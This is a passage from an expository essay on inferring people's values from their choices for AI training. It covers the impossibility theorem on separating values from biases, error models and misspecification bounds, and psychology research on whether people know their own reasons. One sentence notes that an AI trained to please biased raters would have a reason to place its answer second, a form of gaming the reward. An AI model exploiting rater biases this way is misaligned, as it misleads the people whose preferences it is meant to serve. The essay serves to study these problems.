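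Choosing the model that predicts best, as engineers usually do, won't help here because the table already predicts perfectly. Christiano also doubted that a tidy error model exists. People are not rational agents with some noise added, and a principled search for what the human brain optimises might well arrive at reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their values.

### Any values fit any behaviour

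Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the table doesn't constrain a person's values at all. They describe a person using two parts. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each action in each situation, for how much the person values it. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a pair that satisfies

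p(R) = π

Any reward function passes this test with some planner. For example, let R be a reward function that rewards only answers that rhyme, and let p be a planner that ignores whatever reward function it receives and always outputs the rater's actual policy, π. Then p(R) = π, so R fits everything she would ever do.

Suppose her policy is to pick the longer of any two answers. Here are three pairs that fit it:

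| What she values | How she chooses | Her choice | What an AI should write for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Picks what she values most | Longer answer | Long answers |
| Brevity | Picks what she values least | Longer answer | Short answers |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule, "pick the longer" | Longer answer | Anything |

A more sensible account is that she values accuracy and mistakes length for a sign of it, and this fits her behaviour equally well. Since all these accounts predict the same behaviour, Bayes' rule implies that watching her can't change the odds between them.

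The perverse rater who values brevity is one case of a general construction. For any planner p, define its opposite −p by the rule (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying the opposite planner to the opposite values gives (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, since the two minus signs cancel. Any account of her values and biases, however subtle, therefore predicts exactly the same behaviour as the account that reverses both her values and her planner.

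Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the field that infers reward functions from behaviour, already knew of a milder ambiguity. Suppose the rater takes a training course that ends with a certificate. She might value the course at −2 and the certificate at +5, or the course at +3 and the certificate at 0. Both add up to 3, so she enrols either way. If the company stops awarding certificates, she will still enrol only if she enjoys the course. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of this field and its counterpart in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) cite a proof that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can identify its rewards up to a constant.

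That remedy assumes the agent chooses well. It cannot separate the pairs in the table, because a full policy already covers every environment, including the one without certificates, and every pair fits that policy in all of them.

An AI that picked the wrong pair could do a lot of harm. *Regret* is the gap between the score of the best available policy and that of the policy actually followed. Suppose the best policy scores max under some reward function R, the worst scores min, and the AI's policy scores V. Its regret under R is max − V. Under −R the worst policy becomes the best, so the AI's regret is V − min. The two regrets add up to max − min, so at least one is half of that or more. If long answers score 10 and short ones 0, an AI that hedges with medium answers scoring 5 has a regret of 5 whether the rater prefers long answers or short ones.

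Armstrong and Mindermann take this *half-maximal regret* bound from earlier work on corrupted rewards. It is a worst case over every possible reward function, including absurd ones, so it doesn't predict how badly a real system would do. But it means that an AI that assumes nothing about the planner can't rule out a loss at least half the size of the largest possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

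The pairs in the table look contrived, and scientists usually dismiss contrived hypotheses with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor doesn't rule out these pairs. They measure a pair's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair.

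Suppose the shortest program for the rater's policy is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour must together take at least about that many bits, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. But a short wrapper can turn the policy into such a pair. One wrapper adds a reward function that is zero everywhere and a planner that follows the policy regardless of reward. Another adds a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. If each wrapper takes a hundred bits, these degenerate pairs are within about a hundred bits of the shortest possible.

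A sensible account probably needs more, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is in each situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of her values would have to include such details and identify which of them were mistakes. If that took a thousand extra bits, and each extra bit halved a hypothesis's probability, the sensible account would start out less probable by a factor of about 2^900.

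Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. It might be false if people's brains contain something like a planner and a reward function, because the sensible pair could then be the shortest way to write down the policy. But adding a short wrapper to the sensible pair would produce the degenerate pairs, so they would be about as short.

Simplicity can't reliably rule out the mirror image either. Two negations turn (p, R) into (−p, −R) or back again, so neither can be much longer than the other. A ten-bit difference would still make the shorter one about a thousand times more probable, but the argument doesn't establish which one is shorter.

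One technical way around this result is to choose a convenient programming language, since the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible account of the rater while every other account takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as negating a reward function or finding the largest of several numbers, have short programs. This part of the result is semi-formal because nobody has an agreed definition of a reasonable language. But an invented language wouldn't be much use to an observer, who would need to know the right account already to design it.

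Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Nor does requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, because a contrived pair can meet this requirement by using a fixed rule in some situations and a made-up reward function in the rest.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns an observer who knows the policy completely and assumes nothing about how values lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake, called *normative assumptions*, because observation alone can't supply them. They don't conclude that such assumptions are hard to find.

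If we assume that the rater's values affect what she does, we can dismiss the account on which she values nothing. If we assume that she gets what she wants more often than she would by choosing at random, we can dismiss the account on which she values the opposite of what she chooses. Few people would object to either assumption. It is harder to dismiss the account on which she never makes a mistake, and so values picking the second option for its own sake. To reject it, we have to say which of her habits she would be better off without.

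People constantly make such judgements about each other, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They use a hand of poker to show how much the interpretation of behaviour depends on these assumptions. Alice holds strong cards and can call or fold. She may want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confident manner, that he is ahead. She calls in both cases, even though the two goals are exact opposites in this hand.

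Most of us would settle the matter by watching Alice play a hand where she knew Bob's cards. If she called when she was sure to win, we would conclude that she was after the money. But we would be assuming that she tries to get what she wants. For a perverse Alice, the same call would point to the opposite goal. (Whether seeing the workings of her mind would settle the matter is a separate question.)

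Armstrong has also described an optimistic case in which people's shared theory of mind, their ability to attribute beliefs and desires to one another, supplies the missing labels. An AI could then learn the assumptions people use from how they interpret one another. This seems the most promising reply to the theorem and could help a lot in everyday cases, but it is less reliable where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The whistleblower study also showed that a model can learn people's verdicts without learning the motives they attribute.

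The observer makes assumptions about values even earlier, when deciding what to ask. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that a person could make infinitely many comparisons, and argues that choosing which few to use requires a substantive theory of what values are. For example, an observer who only asks the rater to compare single answers would learn little about whether she minds patients coming to rely on a chatbot.

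### Assuming the mistakes, or learning them

The most common error model, called *noisy rationality* or *Boltzmann rationality*, treats mistakes as random slips. It makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the action's total value to the person, including later consequences, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. With two options, the odds of picking one over the other are exp(β × the difference in value). If the rater picks the longer of two answers 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so β times the difference in value is ln 4, or about 1.39.

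Separating values from mistakes can work very well in a narrow domain. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used Google Maps data on 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimates improved route quality by 16–24%. Drivers make mistakes about routes, but most want to arrive without much trouble, and a wrong turn is usually just a slip.

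Noisy rationality fails when a person keeps making the same mistake, because the model represents the mistake as something the person values. If the raters' lean towards the second response in *HelpSteer2-Preference* was only a habit, a noisy-rational model with β set to 1 would still assign being second a value of 0.13, the natural logarithm of the ratio of second choices to first choices. An AI trained to please such raters would have a small reason to arrange for its answer to come second.

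An observer can do better by building known biases into the planner. Suppose the rater has ten days to finish a batch of work that takes 10 units of effort and brings her a payment worth 24 the next day. She is prone to what psychologists call *hyperbolic discounting*, so anything d days away feels worth 1/(1 + d) as much. Working today feels worth −10 + 24/2 = 2, while working tomorrow feels worth −10/2 + 24/3 = 3, so she puts it off. She does the same each day until the last, when she can no longer postpone the work and does it because 2 is better than nothing.

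An observer who assumed only random slips would spend nine days becoming surer that the payment hardly mattered to her, but could recover the 24 if its planner allowed for this kind of impatience. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with biases of this sort. But calling the impatience a bias is still an assumption, because the rater may really value today's rest more than tomorrow's.

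Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to avoid listing the biases in advance by learning the planner from demonstrations across similar tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work of this kind that either started the learned planner close to noisy rationality and then adapted it to the person's systematic errors, or trained it on tasks where the researchers already knew the reward function. According to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases without any prior knowledge is difficult, as the theorem would lead us to expect.

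Known rewards can help a lot when they are available. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses examples of behaviour paired with the reward behind it to train a model that infers rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The method scored close to the maximum on an earlier test of inference from flawed behaviour. In simulated robotics tasks, it inferred rewards from arbitrarily bad demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. However, new behaviour must resemble the training examples, and someone must supply the rewards for those examples. An experimenter who sets the task can supply them because she knows the goal, but nobody has a list of the rater's values to pair with her clicks.

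### When the error model is slightly wrong

No error model of a real person will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred values. Hong and colleagues found both a worst case and a reassuring one. In the worst case, they take any set of observed choices from a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal, and construct a person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the observer's model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This person deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

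The reassuring result needs a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

(2/c) × (average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model)

where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the divergence is a standard measure (Kullback–Leibler) of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Halving the model's divergence from the person halves the bound.

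Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft onto a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the pad was from how they flew. Its estimates steadily improved as the researchers shifted its model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards a program that imitated these people. This is encouraging, but unlike in the rater's case, the observer had only one number to infer and everyone agreed that a crash was a mistake.

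A model that assumes noisy rationality tolerates some kinds of error, while one that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the noisy model correctly identifies the best policies for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. Suppose the rater picks the more accurate of two answers 60% of the time when it comes second and 55% when it comes first. The observer can still tell which answer she prefers, despite her bias. But if padding impresses her so much that she picks the accurate answer only 45% of the time, the observer will wrongly infer that she values padding over accuracy.

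These guarantees also require the observer to know how the person discounts the future and how actions lead to outcomes. Suppose she counts next year's benefits at 0.90 of their value, and chooses between a benefit worth 100 today and one worth 112 in a year. The later one feels worth 100.8 today, so she narrowly prefers it. An observer who assumes 0.92 instead will estimate the later benefit at 100.8 ÷ 0.92, or 109.6. An AI that acted on this estimate but discounted by her real 0.90 would value the later benefit at 98.6 today and give her the earlier one, even though she prefers the later one.

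The order flipped here only because the options were almost tied. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that much larger errors are possible. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. If the observer has the discount rate wrong by any amount, no guarantee tighter than 0.5 is possible, and at that distance the reward functions are almost unrelated. The same holds for any error about how actions lead to outcomes.

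Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed behaviour. The result holds partly because someone who faintly likes long answers and someone who faintly dislikes them both choose almost at random, so a tiny error can make the observer confuse the two. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the strength of a preference, so it treats these people as opposites. But if both are nearly indifferent, neither would lose much by getting the answer the other prefers.

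That helps to explain why the two groups reach such different conclusions. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, and they compare reward functions by the distance between their parameters. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank every policy in opposite orders. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving open how often log-concavity holds. Skalse and Abate's own guarantees have to cover every possible reward function, which is a harsh standard if most reward functions are nothing like human values.

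Hong and colleagues' bound can also be too loose to show that a small error is harmless. For a person with two options, rewards no larger than 1, and a true discount rate of 0.90 that the observer takes to be 0.91, the bound allows a divergence of up to 4.4. A model that predicted 99-to-1 odds when the person was equally likely to choose either option would have a divergence of only 1.6. The experiments are better evidence than the bound that small errors are often harmless, but they cover only simple tasks.

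### Learning from people who are still making mistakes

Several results from 2026 concern people who haven't yet worked out how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still discovering which films she likes. An observer that knows only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero can learn which kind of film she likes best, but not how she values the rest. Once she has settled on thrillers, her choices don't show whether she prefers comedy to horror.

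The observer can learn more if she keeps making noisy-rational slips. Suppose she chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and horror 10%. With β set to 1, she values thrillers ln 2 (0.69) more than comedies, and comedies ln 3 (1.10) more than horror. The observer can infer from her slips how she ranks the options she usually rejects, but only by assuming that she slips less often when more is at stake.

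*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the detailed error model with a limit on how far each person's choices fall short of the best possible. If an observer knows that the limit for one person is 0.1, it can discard every reward function under which that person's choices would fall further short. Each additional person's choices can rule out more. Kim and colleagues prove that if a group's behaviour covers enough cases, it can be enough to recover the reward functions that an ideal demonstrator would have revealed, even if no one in the group is close to ideal.

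The observer needs some basis for setting the limits, though, and if it sets one too low, it may rule out the rater's true values. A reward function that values everything equally is always within the limits, because under it no choice is worse than any other. Kim and colleagues therefore need further criteria to exclude the rater who values nothing.

Collecting more behaviour doesn't replace these assumptions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the goal of their task. An observer that misjudges only how random the demonstrators are learns a rescaled reward. But when the demonstrators are mistaken about the goal, the learned reward contains the same mistake, and "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

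Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that an observer can simply take the rater's word for which of her choices were mistakes, because such judgements shift with the order of the questions and the way someone presents the issue. They cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles. When the experimenters argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds about what rationality required.

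## Whether people know their own reasons

Even if the rater can't reliably tell which of her choices were mistakes, she may still know why she made them. If she says she picked the ibuprofen answer because it included a warning, the observer has to decide how far to believe her. Psychologists have tested explanations like hers by setting up situations where they knew what had influenced people, then asking those people for their reasons.

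The best-known evidence that people get their own reasons wrong comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of the 52 people mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually all of them denied that it had affected their choice.

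In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. The pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the average frequency of the target word doubled, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

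A third group of students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and half saw him being cold and rigid. Most of those who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. These traits were essentially the same in both versions, so the students' feelings about him must have affected their ratings. But those who disliked him said his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

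People also claimed influences that weren't there. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the scene more powerful.

Nisbett and Wilson chose these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, so the results can't tell us how often people are wrong in general. (They admitted that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations.)

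### Explanations anyone could give

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain themselves by judging which causes are plausible, using theories they share with those around them. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have reached that answer without looking inward, by considering why people generally enjoy parties and then checking that nobody he strongly disliked had come.

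If that is right, an outsider who knows only the general situation should explain a person's judgements as well as the person does. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. Four details each appeared in some versions of the file but not others: she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. A fifth factor was whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged her on four qualities and said how much each factor had influenced each judgement. Outsiders who never saw a file said how such facts would influence their own judgements.

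| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she is | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about intelligence, presumably because everyone learns that good credentials are a sign of it. But the outsiders were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

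These correlations compare group averages, which can hide self-knowledge. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and every reader knew which way it had affected her. The average effect and the average report would both be zero. An outsider who guessed "no effect" would match both averages without knowing anything about any one reader. This could explain why the outsiders did so well on intelligence. It can't explain the readers' reports about liking, because if each reader had been right about herself, the averages should have been roughly right too.

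### Explaining a choice they never made

Averages also can't show that any one person's explanation is false. About half of the students who said "Tide" would probably have said it without the word pairs, perhaps because their mothers used it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to detect false explanations from individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he secretly slid the other photograph across instead.

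People spotted only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when swaps they reported afterwards are included. They missed swaps between dissimilar faces about as often as swaps between similar ones, and their explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for their real choices. Some cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. A few praised a smile while looking at a solemn face, so some trace of their original reason had survived.

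Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*. Their follow-up paper, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. The comment about dark hair looks like a clear case of *confabulation*, a sincere explanation of one's own behaviour that doesn't match its causes. Because the false explanations so closely resembled ordinary ones, Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that ordinary ones are often confabulated too. The resemblance alone doesn't show this, because a person who can invent a convincing reason for a choice she didn't make may still give the true reason for one she did.

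The explanations may also have been insincere. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped the chosen picture on eight of 30 trials. People reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick, showed them all 30 pairs and asked which ones had involved a swap. The participants picked out 115 of 138 swaps that they hadn't reported. Their pupils had also widened when the wrong picture appeared, as pupils tend to do when people are surprised.

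Many who had kept quiet said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Ten people never reported a swap, and eight of them said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. If they knew it was the wrong picture, they were playing along rather than confabulating.

This criticism is weaker for the original experiment, which used faces and a human conjuror. When Grassi and colleagues repeated their own experiment with faces, 23 people later identified only 20 of 68 unreported swaps, although their pupils had widened on the others too. Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so some people may have noticed a swap and then forgotten which pair it involved. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews had confirmed the effect was real, and that his participants hadn't simply been afraid to say something odd was happening.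 But in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, detection among adolescents rose from about 10% at the time to about 55% when researchers asked afterwards, so silence at the moment of a swap is weak evidence that someone missed it.

An invented explanation might also affect what a person chooses next. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in earlier studies came within seconds to like the swapped-in option more. Grassi and colleagues cite reports of similar shifts in political attitudes, along with some conflicting results, and suspect that people had changed their minds and then forgotten their first choice. To show that the explanation causes these shifts, an experiment would have to swap every participant's choice but ask only some participants to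 explain it.

If explaining a choice does change later ones, the observer has a problem like the one Moore described, where an input alters the machine being tested. A warning that did not affect the rater's first choice could influence her second, because she has now told someone that warnings matter to her.

### Truthful answers to the wrong question

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that many of the classic studies asked people about their reasons in the wrong way. They say a fair test of awareness should be unaffected by things like a wish to look sensible, ask about the information that drove the decision, come during the decision or straight after it, and give people a good chance to retrieve what they know.

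Newell and Shanks argue that the stockings study fails the second of these. Shoppers tend to look at the pairs one at a time from left to right. If a shopper keeps a favourite as she goes and switches whenever the next pair is no worse, she will end up with the last pair, because they are all identical. She compared the pairs only on quality, so she is telling the truth when she says that she chose on quality and that position didn't influence her. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views one flat a day from Monday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

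This is a good defence of the shopper's honesty, but it doesn't help an observer much. If someone rearranged the stockings, she would buy a different pair, and an observer who relied on her explanation wouldn't expect that. Similarly, a rater who keeps a running favourite might truthfully say that the second answer seemed at least as accurate as the first. An observer couldn't tell from her explanation that swapping the order of the answers could change her choice.

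Newell and Shanks are also more optimistic than earlier reviewers about whether professionals know how they weight different cues. Policy-capturing studies had often found a poor match between the weights experts stated and those fitted to their judgements. For 13 stockbrokers, the correlation was only 0.34. But the experts usually had to state their weights once, after a long series of judgements, and recognising something is easier than recalling it. In one study, doctors made prescribing decisions about 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later they saw twelve bar charts, one of which showed the weights fitted to their own decisions, and picked the three that seemed most like their own. Their chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

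Some evidence for unconscious influence has a statistical flaw as well. Researchers often test whether participants noticed something, select those who appear not to have noticed, and show that it influenced them anyway. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, points out that if the awareness test is noisy, the selected group will include people who did notice but scored badly by chance. *Progressing, not regressing* checked the awareness measures in 18 experiments and found that only four were reliable.

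Stimuli that people can't see may have only modest effects. In *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, people who had to base decisions on masked stimuli were right 58% of the time when the decision was simple, and not reliably better than chance when it was complex. But the rater can see how long an answer is, and she may fail to mention its length because it doesn't strike her as a reason.

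### A hundred choices, nine weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured each participant's self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby, and participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't mention that they would have to describe it afterwards. Another group chose between real films in the same way, and had to watch the trailer of one of the films they chose.

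Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute and which method they had used. Besides weighing up all the attributes in full, they could have taken three shortcuts:

- They could decide on a single attribute and ignore the rest.
- They could give the same weight to every attribute that mattered to them.
- They could note which option was better on each attribute and ignore how much better it was.

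Some of these can be combined, which makes six methods in all. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices to find the most likely method and weights. Only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum. Earlier studies of this kind assumed everybody did, so they may have counted some correct self-descriptions as wrong.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
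| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who named the exact method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have identified the exact method one time in six, or about 17%. About half of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it, but the others did nearly as well (third row).

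Morris and colleagues described the homes study to 147 decision scientists, who underestimated the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted a higher value. Senior faculty members did worst, with an average prediction of 0.32. But the scientists were almost exactly right about the method, predicting that 36% of people would name it correctly.

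Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. The researchers could not predict it from tests of attention and reasoning, experience of choosing homes or films, or questionnaires about self-reflection. An observer therefore can't identify the reliable raters by asking them how self-aware they are.

### What the paid observers missed

Morris and colleagues then applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard, that a person's account must be more accurate than an outsider's. They matched each new participant with someone from the first homes study or the film study. These observers saw the same 100 pairs, learned which option the other person had chosen each time, and clicked on it themselves. Then they answered the same questions about that person's weights and method. Unlike the original participants, they earned a bonus for accuracy.

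The observers still did worse than the people who made the choices. Their average correlation with the fitted weights was roughly 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower. They were also less likely to name the exact method. For this kind of choice, Nisbett and Wilson were wrong to think that outsiders would do as well as the people themselves.

Participants could have given accurate reports without observing their own minds at work, by remembering earlier choices or relying on a private theory such as "I'm someone who would hate a small home". Morris and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the accuracy, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their partners demographically did no better than those who didn't. They regard introspection as plausible but unproven. An AI trying to learn someone's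 weights can use an accurate report whether or not it came from introspection.

The choices contained information about the choosers' weights that the human observers failed to extract from a hundred tables, at least for choosers of the kinds the model allows. When the researchers ran their procedure on simulated choosers whose weights they knew, it recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of the choosers. For the real participants, the "true" weights came from a model fitted to their choices. A program that ran the same fit on the same 100 choices would reproduce those weights exactly, so its correlation would be 1 by construction, and it would beat nearly all the participants at describing themselves.

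The study shows that people know something about their choices that human observers miss. Its design could not have shown that this information is absent from the choices themselves. Suppose one woman looks only at size, and another weighs all nine attributes but lets size outweigh the rest. Like Ann and Beth, they will make the same choices, and the fitting procedure will favour the single-attribute method for both because it is simpler. If the second woman says that she considered everything, the study will count her report as wrong, even though it might be the only available evidence of how she differs from the first.

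To find out whether people's reports of their reasons add anything to a complete record of their choices, researchers would need to check the reports against evidence other than those choices, such as thoughts spoken aloud during the task.

Real observers rarely have a complete set of a person's choices, however, and the person's own report can greatly reduce how much data they need. Morris and colleagues needed many choices to measure one person's weights accurately, and 100 choices at a minimum of seven seconds each take nearly twelve minutes. Rating nine attributes is much quicker. An AI that had seen only five of someone's choices could learn a great deal from those ratings, even if it would eventually have worked out the weights from further choices.

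### How far to believe her

People's accuracy may depend on what they have to explain, which would account for both the pessimistic and the optimistic findings. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right when the real influences are noticeable and plausible and have few plausible rivals. They expected people to be particularly bad at noticing the effects of the order and position of the options, contrast with whatever they had just seen, and *anchors*, which are starting figures that pull an estimate towards them. Morris and colleagues listed every attribute by name in their tables, and all nine were sensible things to care about. They suspect that people would find it harder to notice the influence of attributes that nobody had spelled out, and that people might not want to notice or admit their biases in choices about others.

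The rater's job falls somewhere in between. If the company asked her to compare answers with labelled scores for accuracy, tone and completeness, we could put a good deal of trust in her account of how she traded them off. But she usually reads two blocks of prose, and nothing on the screen lists length as an attribute. Her statement that she cares about accuracy is still useful evidence, though her denial that length or position affected her is very weak evidence.

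The rater is a better source on what went through her mind than on what caused her choice. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they were paying attention to, what they felt and what they intended, often better than an observer could. If she says that she was looking for a safe dose, or that she never finished reading the first answer, an AI can use these facts to explain her choice without accepting her own explanation of it.

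An AI can treat the explanation itself as one more piece of behaviour, and ask how probable it would be under each hypothesis about its cause. Here are some invented figures for raters who chose the longer ibuprofen answer, the one with the warning:

| Reason she gives | If the warning led to her choice | If the length led to her choice |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | 90% | 60% |
| The length | 3% | 30% |
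| Something else | 7% | 10% |

Suppose the AI starts out thinking the two causes equally likely. If the rater cites the warning, the odds that it was the cause become 90 to 60. That raises the probability to only 60%, because most raters would cite the warning whatever had led to their choice. If she cites the length, the odds that it was the cause become 30 to 3, a probability of 91%. An unusual or unflattering explanation can therefore be much stronger evidence than one almost anyone would give.

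The AI could also estimate these percentages instead of guessing them. It could use pairs in which length and warnings vary independently to work out what influenced each rater, then compare this with what she says. If her explanations proved accurate there, the AI would have some reason to rely on them in cases it couldn't test, although a rater who explains her choices between drug answers well may be worse at explaining her choices between poems. Newell and Shanks's standards suggest that the AI should ask soon after the choice, show her the same answers again, and make clear that it wants to know what she relied on rather than what she thinks a good rater should rely on.

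It is worth asking a rater separately what she thinks she ought to rely on. Morris and colleagues asked their participants which strategies they had used for these choices and which strategies people *should* use, but did not analyse the second set of answers in the paper. If a rater says that length swayed her but shouldn't have, she is calling one of her own habits a mistake, which an AI could not learn from her choices alone. An AI that accepts her judgement makes the normative assumption that her opinion of how to choose should overrule the way she actually chose.

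## Knowledge that people can use but cannot state

Sometimes the rater may see at once, and correctly, that something is wrong with an answer about ibuprofen but be unable to say how she can tell. Philosophers call this *tacit knowledge*, meaning knowledge that shows in what a person can do but that they can't put into words. The term comes from the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) points out that a person who knows how to ride a bicycle usually can't tell anyone how they keep their balance. Polanyi later wrote, more generally, that "we can know more than we can tell".

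### Unsaid, bodily and shared

*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, by the sociologist Harry Collins, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why people fail to state it.

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is merely unsaid. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the listener needs to hear. A rater might never mention that she skips the opening sentence of every answer, because she assumes that everyone does.
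- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the cyclist's balance.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person has it by taking part in that community's life.

Collins illustrates the collective kind with a master baker. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book, he says that machines can do much of the baker's work but can't judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. He thinks people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but not the collective kind "as far as we can foresee".

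An observer of one person could hope to recover what she has left unsaid, by asking better questions or by noticing it in what she does. With good enough instruments, the observer could also describe what her body does. (The description might not help anyone else to ride a bicycle, but the observer isn't trying to ride one.)

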